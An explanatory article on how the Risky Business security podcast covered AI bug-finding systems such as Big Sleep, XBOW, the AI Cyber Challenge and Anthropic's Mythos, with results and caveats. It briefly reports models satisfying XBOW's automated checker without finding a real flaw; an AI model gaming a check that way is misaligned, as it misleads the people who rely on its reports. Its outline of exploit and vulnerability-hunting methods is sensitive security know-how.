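# Patrick Gray and Risky Business on AI-driven vulnerability discovery: Big Sleep, XBOW and the AI Cyber Challenge

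## Who is Patrick Gray, and how does Risky Business cover AI bug finding?

Patrick Gray is an Australian journalist who has written about computer security since 2001 and has hosted Risky Business, a weekly security podcast, since 2007. In late 2024 the show began covering news of AI systems that find flaws in software. Early subjects were Big Sleep, a bug hunter built by Google; XBOW, a company whose automated tester climbed the rankings of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws; and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs had to find and repair flaws without human help. Since then, Gray and his colleagues have been trying to work out on air how good such systems are and whom they help.

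Gray trained as an electronics engineer. In an interview from about 2017, SPYSCAPE's *Patrick Gray*, he recalled doing community radio as a teenager and knowing a lot of hackers at high school. According to the Risky Business staff page, he worked on ZDNet Australia's news desk and went freelance in 2004, writing for Wired.com, The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald. He told SPYSCAPE that he was sick of writing the same things for a general IT readership and wanted to get into the technical detail. The first episode of Risky Business came out on 20 February 2007. These biographies don't include any jobs finding software flaws, so his expertise is that of a reporter who has spent two decades talking to people who do that work.

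Gray is now chief executive and publisher of Risky Business Media, a small media company, and not everything it publishes is his opinion. Risky Business' *About* page lists two newsletters. The journalist Catalin Cimpanu writes Risky Bulletin. Tom Uren, formerly of Australia's signals intelligence agency, writes Seriously Risky Business, which Gray edits.

### The other voices

Adam Boileau was Gray's regular co-host when the AI bug finders first came up. He used to develop exploits and work as a penetration tester, breaking into organisations' systems with their permission and reporting the weaknesses, so he has done by hand much of what these tools automate.

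James Wilson has more than twenty years of experience in software and network engineering, including at Apple, where he led the teams behind Mail, Calendar and the iCloud Data Protection frameworks. He was appearing on the main show by 18 March 2026, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Patrick Gray*. By August, the notes to Risky Business #847 listed him as technology editor and Boileau as "co-host at large". Wilson also presents most of the Features podcast, a separate interview series. Much of the company's 2026 material on AI and software flaws appeared there without Gray.

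Brad Arkin, an occasional guest co-host, has been chief security officer at Adobe, chief security and trust officer at Cisco, and chief trust officer at Salesforce. He listed these titles on the show in May 2026, after Gray joked that he had also captained the Titanic and piloted the Hindenburg, according to StationLM's machine-made transcript, *Risky Business #836* (2026). Arkin returned in August for Risky Business #848.

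Amberleigh Jack, the in-house producer and editor, began as a music journalist and radio producer. Her brother Barnaby was a well-known hacker. She first appeared on the main show in the August 2025 episode on AI bug hunting.

The show's influence is harder to document than its hosts' careers. Podnews' *Risky Business* listing calls it a "must-listen digest for information security pros", but that is the show's own marketing. *Risky Business*, a page of podcast chart data, ranks it third among technology news podcasts on Apple's British chart on one day in July 2025. The guests are better evidence. Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, came on to talk about Google's bug hunter, and Rob Joyce, a former executive of the US National Security Agency, co-hosted that autumn. Outside his own company, Gray has a contributor's page at the US national security publication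 Lawfare (Lawfare's *Patrick Gray*) and a speaker's page at an Australian security conference (AUSCERT's *Patrick Gray*). This suggests that senior practitioners take him seriously, though how often security teams have changed their plans because of something he said is unknown.

### What the sponsors pay for

Vendors pay for a good part of what the show publishes. A weekly episode runs about an hour and opens with Gray discussing the news with his co-hosts and sometimes a guest. Most episodes also include an interview with someone from that week's sponsor. Devicie, a device management company, sponsored the August 2025 episode with Adkins, and its representative talked about the end of support for Windows 10. Nothing in the episode notes suggests that Google paid for Adkins's appearance, though she was a Google executive describing a Google product.

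Other formats are entirely advertising, and the company is blunt about it. In a 2019 entry on its *Podcasts* page, Risky Business wrote of its series of long vendor interviews, "Everyone you hear in Soap Box paid to be here." In another series, Snake Oilers, three vendors pitch their products in each edition. One of the pitches in the autumn 2025 episode list came from Horizon3, which sells automated penetration testing and so works in much the same market as XBOW.

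The distinction between paid and unpaid content matters here because the same arguments appear in both. In episode #836, from May 2026, for example, Gray said at the start that the sponsor interview, with Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, would take up a theme from the news segment, that AI was pushing defenders back towards prevention. In that paid interview, Atkinson said AI models are "basically infinity script kiddies" (a script kiddie is an attacker who runs other people's tools without much skill). The episode's notes also cite work by the web security researcher James Kettle as evidence that any model can find new flaws, and they link to an interview with him whose title begins with "Sponsored".

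None of this makes the arguments wrong, and anyone who looks can see the labels. *The Origins of Risky Business with Patrick Gray*, an ExploreSec interview, lists editorial independence from sponsors among its topics, but the published summary leaves out how he says he maintains it. Gray also sits on the board of Knocknoc, a network access company that has sponsored the show.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

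Much of the disagreement about AI bug finding comes from treating several jobs as one. An invented example helps to separate them.

Suppose thousands of apps share a small open-source library that opens photographs. Each photo file can hold a caption, with a number just before it giving its length. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory, reads the number and copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. A 300-byte caption spills 44 bytes into whatever the app keeps next in memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. It is also a zero-day as long as no fix exists, usually because the maintainers don't know about it.

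One way to find it is fuzzing, which means running the library on huge numbers of automatically altered photographs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing takes little human effort, and a crash is strong evidence of a bug. But if the library reads captions only when a rarely used setting is on, random changes may never reach the faulty line. A human reviewer reads the code and can notice the missing check without a crash. But good reviewers are scarce, and the library may be very long.

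A language model starts from the source code, as the reviewer does, and outputs a guess that nothing limits the caption length. With a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, it can then build a photo with a 300-byte caption and try it. The methods can also be combined. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes how Buttercup, which the security firm Trail of Bits entered in AIxCC, paired language models with fuzzers and other conventional analysis tools.

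The guess may be wrong, since another part of the library may already reject long captions before the copying starts. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, told an audience that he had given them good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW therefore confirms its findings with ordinary deterministic code, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. An easy check for the photo library is to open the file and see whether the app crashes.

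Turning a crash into an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, requires more work. The attacker has to choose those 44 extra bytes so that they overwrite something useful, such as the address of the next instruction the app will run, and get past defences that randomise memory addresses. Someone who is very good at spotting missing length checks may be very bad at writing exploits.

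A well-meaning finder reports the bug privately to the maintainers and withholds the details until they have a fix ready, which is called coordinated disclosure. If the maker runs a bug bounty, it pays the finder for the report. The fix, or patch, might be two lines that refuse any caption over 256 bytes. That patch could stop the crash and still be a bad one, because some users may have photographs with long captions that used to open by luck, and the same copying mistake may remain in the code that handles place names.

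Publishing the fix starts a race, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Gray said on #836 that he knew people in the early 2000s whose job was turning patches into exploits, according to StationLM's transcript. Meanwhile, every app developer has to adopt the new library, and every user has to install the new app. Those who can't update quickly can rely on hardening, which means making a system more difficult to reach or break into. For example, a company might block photographs from unknown senders.

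DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) treated these as distinct skills. It rewarded teams for finding vulnerabilities, proving they existed and patching them correctly, with further credit for speed and accuracy (Trail of Bits, 2025). Proof here means something like the photo that crashes the app, which falls short of a finished exploit. Headline counts usually cover only the finding. In *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, Cimpanu (2026) reported in May 2026 that, according to the AI company Anthropic, researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects in the six weeks since the company launched its Mythos model. Each real vulnerability still needs a patch, which users then have to install.

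### Which episodes covered the three systems

Risky Business publishes notes for each episode but usually no transcript. The notes have two parts, a short summary of topics and a longer list of links. A topic in the summary is one the hosts discussed. A link is weaker evidence: they may have spent ten minutes on the story or skipped it. With dates for August 2025 from PodcastAI's *Risky Business* listing, the record looks like this:

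- November 2024: the link list of Risky Business #769 includes a news story about Google using a language model to discover a real-world vulnerability. The full address, in a second copy of the notes from Risky Business, identifies the flaw as one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. This was Big Sleep's first publicised find. The topic summary leaves it out.
- 6 August 2025: Risky Business #801 certainly dealt with both Big Sleep and XBOW, under the title "AI models can hack well now and it's weirding us out". Its summary lists 20 bugs that Google's system reported to open-source projects, XBOW's success on HackerOne, and the question of whether "an AI James Kettle" was coming.
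- 13 August 2025: Risky Business #802 came out five days after the AIxCC result. Its link list has a story on the winners and Trail of Bits' announcement that Buttercup was now open source. The topic summary mentions neither.
- 20 August 2025: the notes to Risky Business #803 contain nothing on any of the three.

One episode definitely includes a discussion of Big Sleep and XBOW, but no published notes show Gray talking about AIxCC. This isn't evidence that he approves of the contest or is indifferent to it.

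Appearances by Trail of Bits, the runner-up, don't clearly fill the gap. Trail of Bits' *Risky Biz* (2026) page lists one in February 2026 and another in September 2025 but gives no topic for either, and the company doesn't appear in the summaries of weekly shows #806 to #810, which ran that autumn. In a later interview, Risky Business' *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026), published on 23 June, the firm's chief executive, Dan Guido, described a joint project with OpenAI to support open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits paid for that interview, and Wilson conducted it.

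The 2026 coverage is more extensive, but it mostly concerns newer systems. In spring the weekly show discussed Mythos. Gray also interviewed Joyce and Andy Boyd, a former head of cyber intelligence at the CIA, about AI in offensive security before a live audience at an event alongside the RSA Conference in San Francisco. The recording is in the Features feed of Risky Business. Episode #836, "You can't patch the bugpocalypse", followed on 6 May. "Bugpocalypse" is the show's name for a flood of AI-found flaws. The episode included a Linux flaw that Theori, which placed third in AIxCC, had found with the help of AI. Wilson introduced Theori as a South Korean security company with an AI tool and did not mention the contest.

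Episode #836 is also the one with a long written record of Gray's own words, but the transcript needs to be used with some care. StationLM's software gets some names wrong ("knock knock" for Knocknoc), gives the size of the same Linux exploit as both 372 and 732 bytes, and runs the speakers together without labels. The list of quotations attributes one line about what security chiefs should be discussing to Arkin, but in context it could just as well be Wilson's.

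## What did Big Sleep, XBOW and the AI Cyber Challenge achieve?

Big Sleep reads source code, XBOW tests live websites from the outside, and the AI Cyber Challenge entrants had to find and patch flaws. Their headline counts therefore measure different things. Most of the figures come from the organisations that built the systems or ran the contest.

### Big Sleep

Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and Project Zero, its in-house team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. It started from the observation that attackers keep exploiting close variants of flaws that have already been patched. In its 2024 account of the work, Project Zero argued that looking for these variants suits a language model better than an open-ended search does, because the search starts from a concrete theory that there is probably a similar bug near the original one.

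The first large trial used a looser version of this method that wasn't limited to security fixes. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent a change and the programmer's note describing it. The agent then searched the current code for related problems. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and could browse the code and run tests in a debugger.

In the successful run, the agent began with a vague suspicion about how SQLite handled certain query conditions. Its first test failed because it relied on an extension missing from that build, so the agent looked for a built-in substitute. The new test crashed the program, but because of a slightly different bug from the one the agent was pursuing. The agent produced a clear explanation only after the crash.

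The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, meaning the program could write to memory just before a block set aside for temporary data. SQLite uses a special marker value in a field that normally holds a column's position, and one function didn't handle it correctly. Project Zero judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. The team reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code appeared in an official release, so it never affected users.

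Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw, partly because one standard fuzzing set-up left out the relevant extension and another contained an older version of the function without the bug. The team then ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the right target for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. But AFL is a poor match for database queries, because most of them become invalid when altered at random. The team admitted this and added that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

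Google has since made roughly that comparison, on different software. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Only a quarter of the specific bugs overlapped, although the overlap was nearer 60% in separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023. In both cases, each method caught many flaws that the other would have missed, and Groß recommends running both.

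In July 2025 Google made a more dramatic claim about a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965 (CVE numbers are the industry's standard labels for publicly known flaws). Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were about to use it. He said Google had seen signs of this in its threat intelligence, Big Sleep had located the flaw, and the company had "cut it off beforehand". Sandra Joyce (2025), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, which suggests that the agent had a good idea of where to look. Neither executive identified the attackers or described the intelligence, so the claim that an attack was imminent rests on Google's word.

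Heather Adkins announced a batch of 20 flaws on 4 August 2025, two days before the Risky Business episode that discussed them. Most were in open-source software such as FFmpeg, which handles audio and video, and ImageMagick, which edits images, according to Dataconomy (2025). Google followed coordinated disclosure and withheld the details until patches were ready, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the flaws were. In a statement carried by Slashdot, Google said that the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention and that a human expert had checked each one before the company reported it.

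Big Sleep's main limitation in this period was that it left repairs to others. FFmpeg depends heavily on volunteers. *fuzzer and security issues*, by the FFmpeg developer Michael (2025), counts 17 open security flaws from Google's fuzzing service that August and notes that fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep were now arriving too. It gives this continuous stream as one reason version 8.0 was late. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes how the maintainers later lost patience in public. The report that annoyed them came without a fix and concerned code for playing the opening frames of a 1995 video game. The bug was real, and an obscure decoder can matter if an attacker can choose which file to send. The maintainers objected that a very rich company had handed the work to volunteers.

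### XBOW

XBOW's engineers first tried their system on practice puzzles and 104 test scenarios of their own, then on open-source web applications whose source code it could read. The open-source work led to 174 vulnerability reports and a backlog of about 650 more. Testing live sites through HackerOne was harder because XBOW had no source code. It had to rely on black-box testing, which means interacting with a site and studying the responses, as an outside attacker would.

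A system that works this way needs a reliable way to tell real flaws from imagined ones. Dolan-Gavitt explained why in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, using the arithmetic of medical tests for rare diseases, which also applies to websites. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the places XBOW examines contains a flaw, and that a language model judges each place correctly 99% of the time. In a million places there are 100 flaws, and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 sound places, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Even a model with 99.9% accuracy would raise about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

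This is why XBOW relies on deterministic checks of evidence that the model has to supply. For example, to confirm cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, XBOW's checking program opens the page in an automated browser and tests whether the code runs. Where the software's owner cooperates, or XBOW runs its own copy, engineers can hide a long random string somewhere an intruder shouldn't be able to reach. If the model returns the string, it must have gained access.

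These checks are good but not perfect. Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions on which a model satisfied the checker without finding a flaw, once because the checker hadn't verified what kind of web address it was opening. Some products also let users read any file on purpose, so a check can succeed where nothing is wrong. Mistakes in a site's own rules, such as letting one customer see another's invoice, are hard to confirm automatically because the checker has to know who should see what. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, some of the company's checks do use a language model.

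XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the company published what happened to them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the site's owner | 130 |
| Accepted as valid ("triaged") but not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of someone else's report | 208 |
| "Informative" (no action needed) | 209 |
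| Not applicable | 36 |

Programme owners had accepted 433 reports, about 41% of the total and 49% of those with a decision. The latter share rises to 72% if duplicates count as genuine finds, which is reasonable when judging whether XBOW can spot flaws. XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, but its own counts contradict that. Many of the "informative" reports did describe real behaviour that the programmes' bounty rules excluded, such as flaws in another firm's software. The better finds included a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines.

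People still decided which kinds of flaw to pursue and built the software that picked promising targets from hundreds of thousands. They also helped to interpret each company's rules, though not always successfully, and one programme removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW found the flaws automatically, but the published figures don't show how many bad reports the reviewers stopped.

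On 18 August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also taken first place globally for the second quarter. Waisman took this as proof that an AI can "perform at the highest level of security research", but a leaderboard cannot establish that. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards* page, the main ranking goes by reputation points, and hackers must opt in to appear on a country's list. Under HackerOne's *Reputation* rules, an accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 depending on how it compares with what that company usually pays. Four accepted reports with the smallest bounties therefore earn 68 points, while one with the largest earns 57. An "informative" report loses no points, and neither do most duplicates. The ranking therefore suits a system that can test thousands of sites at once, even if it is wrong about many of them, and a person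 who spends three months on one very deep flaw will rank low.

HackerOne later began ranking individual researchers separately from "collectives", a category that includes AI-powered teams. In *Hacking in the Age of AI*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that automated hackers did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, while individuals still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide. HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so it has a reason to say this. But Prins's claim fits Dolan-Gavitt's account, since predictable flaws are the easiest for a program to confirm.

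XBOW stopped chasing rank after August 2025 and turned to testing customers' software before release.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws Big Sleep and XBOW missed. AIxCC's organisers dealt with this by planting flaws in copies of real open-source programs, so they knew how many there were to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that most of the planted flaws were new ones modelled on historical flaws, which made it unlikely that a language model had seen the answers in training. Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the competition, but they worked from the organisers' records and consulted every finalist.

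Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist's program, which DARPA called a cyber reasoning system, had about 143 hours, $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The rules banned human help. During rounds, systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and the resources needed to build them, according to Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS* (2025).

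The organisers based points on how much developer time a submission would save. Proving a flaw earned up to 2 points, and patching it correctly earned up to 6. Systems could earn up to 1 point for judging whether an alert from another scanning tool was genuine. Correctly linking the proof, patch and alert for one flaw earned up to 7 points, and linking them wrongly could lose up to 7. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and systems with many wrong answers received a further penalty, which dropped Theori from second place to third.

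Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits won $3 million with 219.4 points, and Theori won $1.5 million with 210.7.

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, which doesn't fit its own counts. DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws, which would make the shares 77% found and 61% patched. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

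These are all combined totals, so a software maintainer who installs one system shouldn't expect it to find 86% of flaws. Trail of Bits' Buttercup found 28 of the planted flaws (44%) and patched 19 (30%).

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task", a term it didn't define in its announcement. Trail of Bits published spending figures for all seven teams totalling about $355,000, or over $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored projects, so either a task was smaller than a project or the $152 excludes some costs. None of these figures includes the two years of development, for which each finalist received $2 million. The $152 is not the price of finding and fixing a flaw, though running these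 systems was probably cheap compared with expert labour.

#### How hard was it?

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by running basic tools on every planted flaw. Ordinary fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63. A simple patching agent, given the crashing input, fixed 31. So fairly standard techniques could handle about half of the contest. The language models helped with much of the rest. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often in code that accepted only very particular inputs.

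The totals overstate how well the systems patched bugs. Experts reviewed patches that had passed every automatic test, and rejected 38% of those from one of the two basic agents and 46% of those from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The better contest systems had error rates of 16% to 21%, so a maintainer would still have to read every patch.

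The biggest gap between the teams came more from reliability than from skill at finding bugs. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout, while Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck stalled partway through, probably because of a single large project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably could have finished in the top three.

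Trail of Bits also concluded that sound engineering mattered more than having the best model. Michael Brown, who led Buttercup's design, told OpenSSF that his team had split the contest into five or six jobs, picked the best technique for each, and treated the rest as "an engineering challenge to chain them together". Fuzzers caused most of the crashes. Language models suggested inputs for the fuzzers and wrote the patches, which were much better than Brown had expected. He noted that the models had probably seen the open-source programs in training, an advantage they wouldn't have with commercial software. The slides for Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) list GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for patching, and Zhang and colleagues say that the team deliberately avoided expensive reasoning models. The slides also describe a practice round in which Buttercup failed after 3 of 18 challenges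 because a filename was too long. When the team reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on all 18.

I would be wary of taking this as a general rule about models, though.

The contest never ran the same system with a strong model and a weak one, so it couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the system around it. The final ranking also closely tracked how much teams spent on language models, and Trail of Bits itself called that money well spent. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in August 2025, when every team had access to similar models, reliability decided much of the order.

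### What the results can and can't show

These systems look modest by the standards of late 2026. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. It also says that language models drafted fixes for most vulnerabilities and that Big Sleep checked code changes every day. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test AI hackers.

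| Result | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep's 2024 SQLite flaw | An AI agent found a serious flaw in heavily tested software | How often it fails, or that it beats a purpose-built fuzzer |
| CVE-2025-6965 | Big Sleep could locate a flaw with help from threat intelligence | That an attack was imminent, except on Google's word |
| Big Sleep's 20 flaws | The first find wasn't a one-off | How serious the flaws were, or who would fix them |
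| XBOW's first places | Automated testing of live sites yields hundreds of valid reports | That XBOW matches the best humans on difficult flaws |
| AIxCC final | Seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 without human help | How one system would do on unfamiliar or closed-source software |

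## How did Gray judge the AI bug finders, and how did his view change?

Gray seems to have accepted early on that AI systems could find real flaws, but his explanation of why they could do so changed. In May 2026 he called Anthropic's Mythos an amazing model, then argued that an expert could get the same results from a weaker one. For other months, the evidence is mostly titles and show notes.

### August 2025

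The first sign of Gray's view is the title of Risky Business #801, *AI models can hack well now and it's weirding us out* (2025). Gray may not have chosen the title, but he runs the company, so he probably didn't strongly disagree with it. The interview with Heather Adkins has no public transcript, so it is unknown whether he pressed her on Big Sleep's weak points. On XBOW, Risky Business linked to a CyberScoop article headlined with the question of whether this was the beginning of the end for human-led bug hunting, and the answer "Not yet".

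The episode's question about "an AI James Kettle" set a high bar. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes the website-testing toolkit Burp Suite. He is known for inventing attack techniques, whereas XBOW mostly did well with kinds of flaw that people had already described. He may have come up simply because of a post, linked in the episode's notes, in which he joked about the hype for his forthcoming talk.

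### April 2026: Mythos

Risky Business was already alarmed before Anthropic announced Mythos. The notes to episode #831, "The AI bugpocalypse begins", from 1 April 2026, describe AI as "getting legitimately good" at finding zero-days on request. The show also linked to a post about a live demonstration of Anthropic's Claude finding zero-days, an account of Claude writing a complete remote exploit for the FreeBSD operating system, and its own experiment in using AI to hunt for iPhone zero-days.

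Within a week, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The radio station KQED reported that Anthropic gave a limited version to about 40 technology companies so they could fix their own products.

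The exploits were a bigger advance than the bug discoveries. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The OpenBSD flaw came from a wide search. Hacker News commenter johnfn quoted Anthropic's figures of a thousand runs for under $20,000, with several dozen other findings.

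Gray, Boileau and Wilson discussed the news on 8 April in Risky Business #832, *Anthropic unveils magical 0day computer God*. The title mocks the announcement, but the show notes take the model seriously, describing it as so good at finding flaws and chaining exploits that "you cant have it". They add that products from F5, Fortinet, Progress and TrueConf were meanwhile "all getting rekt by humans". A company with an unpatched Fortinet device had an urgent problem even if Mythos was not as good as Anthropic claimed. The notes also link to a post in which FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending patches. Its maintainers had criticised Google for not doing so.

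A week later the hosts discussed the reaction to Mythos in #833, Risky Business' *The Great Mythos Freakout of 2026* (2026). The notes begin with the observation that everyone had an opinion about Mythos "even though almost nobody has used it yet". The hosts presumably hadn't used it either. The notes link to both camps, with a guide to building a "Mythosready" security programme and a post by Charlie Miller, a veteran hacker, who recalled that the industry had been through this before with early fuzzers. Old flaws also remained a problem, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had just added an Excel flaw from 2009 to its list of flaws under attack.

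On 22 April, Risky Business discussed the 271 bugs that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found with Mythos. In its notes to episode #834, the show called this "a sign of the bug-pocalypse".

### Provos and Kettle on episode #836

Gray made his fullest argument about AI bug finders on 6 May, in Risky Business' *You can't patch the bugpocalypse* (2026). The speaker must be Gray, because he hands over to Wilson and Arkin by name. He called Mythos "an amazing model for one-shotting bugs", meaning it finds them from a single prompt. But he said Niels Provos had shown that "any old LLM" could find them as effectively if it had "a virtual pen and paper".

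Provos was a distinguished engineer at Google and later head of security at Stripe. He had a personal interest in the OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code himself in November 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes a harness built around a journal that agents can add to but not erase. An orchestrator reads the journal and decides which specialised agent works next, without looking at the target's source code. The procedure is a finite-state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. An agent has to form a theory about a flaw, which must then be tested by running code. Each agent starts afresh and catches up from the saved files, so a long investigation doesn't have to fit into one model's working memory.

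Wilson was most interested in the state machines, because they let an expert write down a method that a model can follow at much greater scale. Gray was struck that a harness for "other lesser models" could recreate findings "that had the whole world in a spin".

Gray then brought in Kettle, whose new tool, he said, also "cuts against this mythos hype". Kettle had built his own methods into a system called the HTTP Terminator and run it against websites with bug bounties, where it found more than he could handle. Gray took this as a sign that specialised tools are still needed as well. He called it "ridiculous" to think that something like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do a penetration test by itself. He mentioned that Claude relies on Prowler, a cloud security scanner, and that someone at PortSwigger had said you can't do a penetration test with only netcat and curl, two basic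 programs for sending data over a network.

The people Gray relied on for this second point sell tools, so they would be expected to make it, though they may well be right. Prowler has sponsored the show, and Gray told his listeners that PortSwigger paid for the interview with Kettle, Risky Business' *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (2026).

### Does the model matter?

Provos's work refutes the idea that only a restricted model like Mythos can find serious old flaws, but it doesn't settle whether Mythos is much better than its predecessors. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* identifies that as the main point in dispute, and Anthropic's case for restricting access depended on it.

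The OpenBSD replication is also weaker evidence than it sounded on air. Provos pointed his harness at code he knew contained the flaw. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness identified the flaw but couldn't prove it, because its sealed-off environment couldn't start an OpenBSD machine. Provos then got the proof without the harness, by steering Opus 4.6 by hand in Claude Code. The model wrote a small fuzzer for the relevant function, which isolated the trigger, and a further test crashed a live system.

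Arkin's summary on the show was "Niels plus Opus 4.6 equals Mythos", which is closer to what happened than Gray's version because it includes Provos. (The list of quotations above the transcript merges this with a sentence by Provos that Arkin was reading aloud.) On Hacker News, johnfn made a similar objection to a different replication, which used small models, writing that Mythos had searched a whole continent for gold, while the replicators had pointed their models at one acre and asked if there was any there.

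Provos's later runs largely answer this. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. In one run, GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, found an 18-year-old flaw in a library's memory-handling code without being told where to look.

Still, GLM, a weaker model, averaged 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per investigation, against roughly 10 million for Opus or Sonnet. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow at all. To assess how dangerous the 18-year-old flaw was, Provos switched to Opus 4.7 because it was stronger at that kind of analysis. He concludes that the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what a harness can get out of it, and that the floor is now low enough for models anyone can use.

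A cleaner test is to keep the harness the same and change the model. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, did this and reported that other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". It was more impressed that, after finding a suspected flaw, Mythos wrote code to trigger it, ran the code, and revised its theory if nothing happened. This fits Anthropic's Firefox numbers. On this evidence, older models were fairly close to Mythos at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

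The lead developer of curl, the small program Gray had mentioned, was less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. But he noted that those tools had already found curl's easier bugs, so even a much better model might have had little left to find.

Wilson's Features series also covered Karsten Nohl's use of models running on ordinary hardware to review source code. His findings were comparable to those of frontier models, according to Risky Business, but cloud models managed the local ones, sorted their output and wrote the reports.

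Gray was therefore right that harnesses and expertise mattered a great deal in May 2026, but that doesn't mean the model mattered little. Arkin gave the best reply during the episode, saying that as models advance, "the amount of skill required to steer that goes down". The expert's advantage is also likely to shrink because Provos has published his framework and Kettle has released his, so people with less skill can now start from a method that took an expert years to develop.

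### The AI James Kettle

Kettle presented his results in August 2026, and they support both Gray and Arkin. His system looks for desync attacks. Many websites pass requests from different visitors over one connection between a front-end and a back-end server. If the two servers disagree about where an attacker's request ends, the leftover piece can interfere with the next visitor's request. In some cases the attacker receives a response meant for someone else, including their login credentials.

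In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) cut 138 internet standards documents into fragments of one to three sentences and had a model invent attacks inspired by each fragment, producing about 30,000 candidates. Ordinary code tried them on 30,000 websites whose owners allowed testing, and roughly 700 were vulnerable. The most productive idea worked on more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. It came from a line about responses, and Kettle would have ignored that line.

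The models were much worse at the next step, turning a vulnerable site into a demonstrated attack. Kettle found that even the most powerful ones made the mistakes of undertrained novices. For example, they treated reusing their own connection as necessary, which produced false alarms, and they gave up if he removed the option, so he eventually gave them a fake setting that did nothing. He also moved the final check into deterministic code, much as XBOW had done, and got false positives down to zero.

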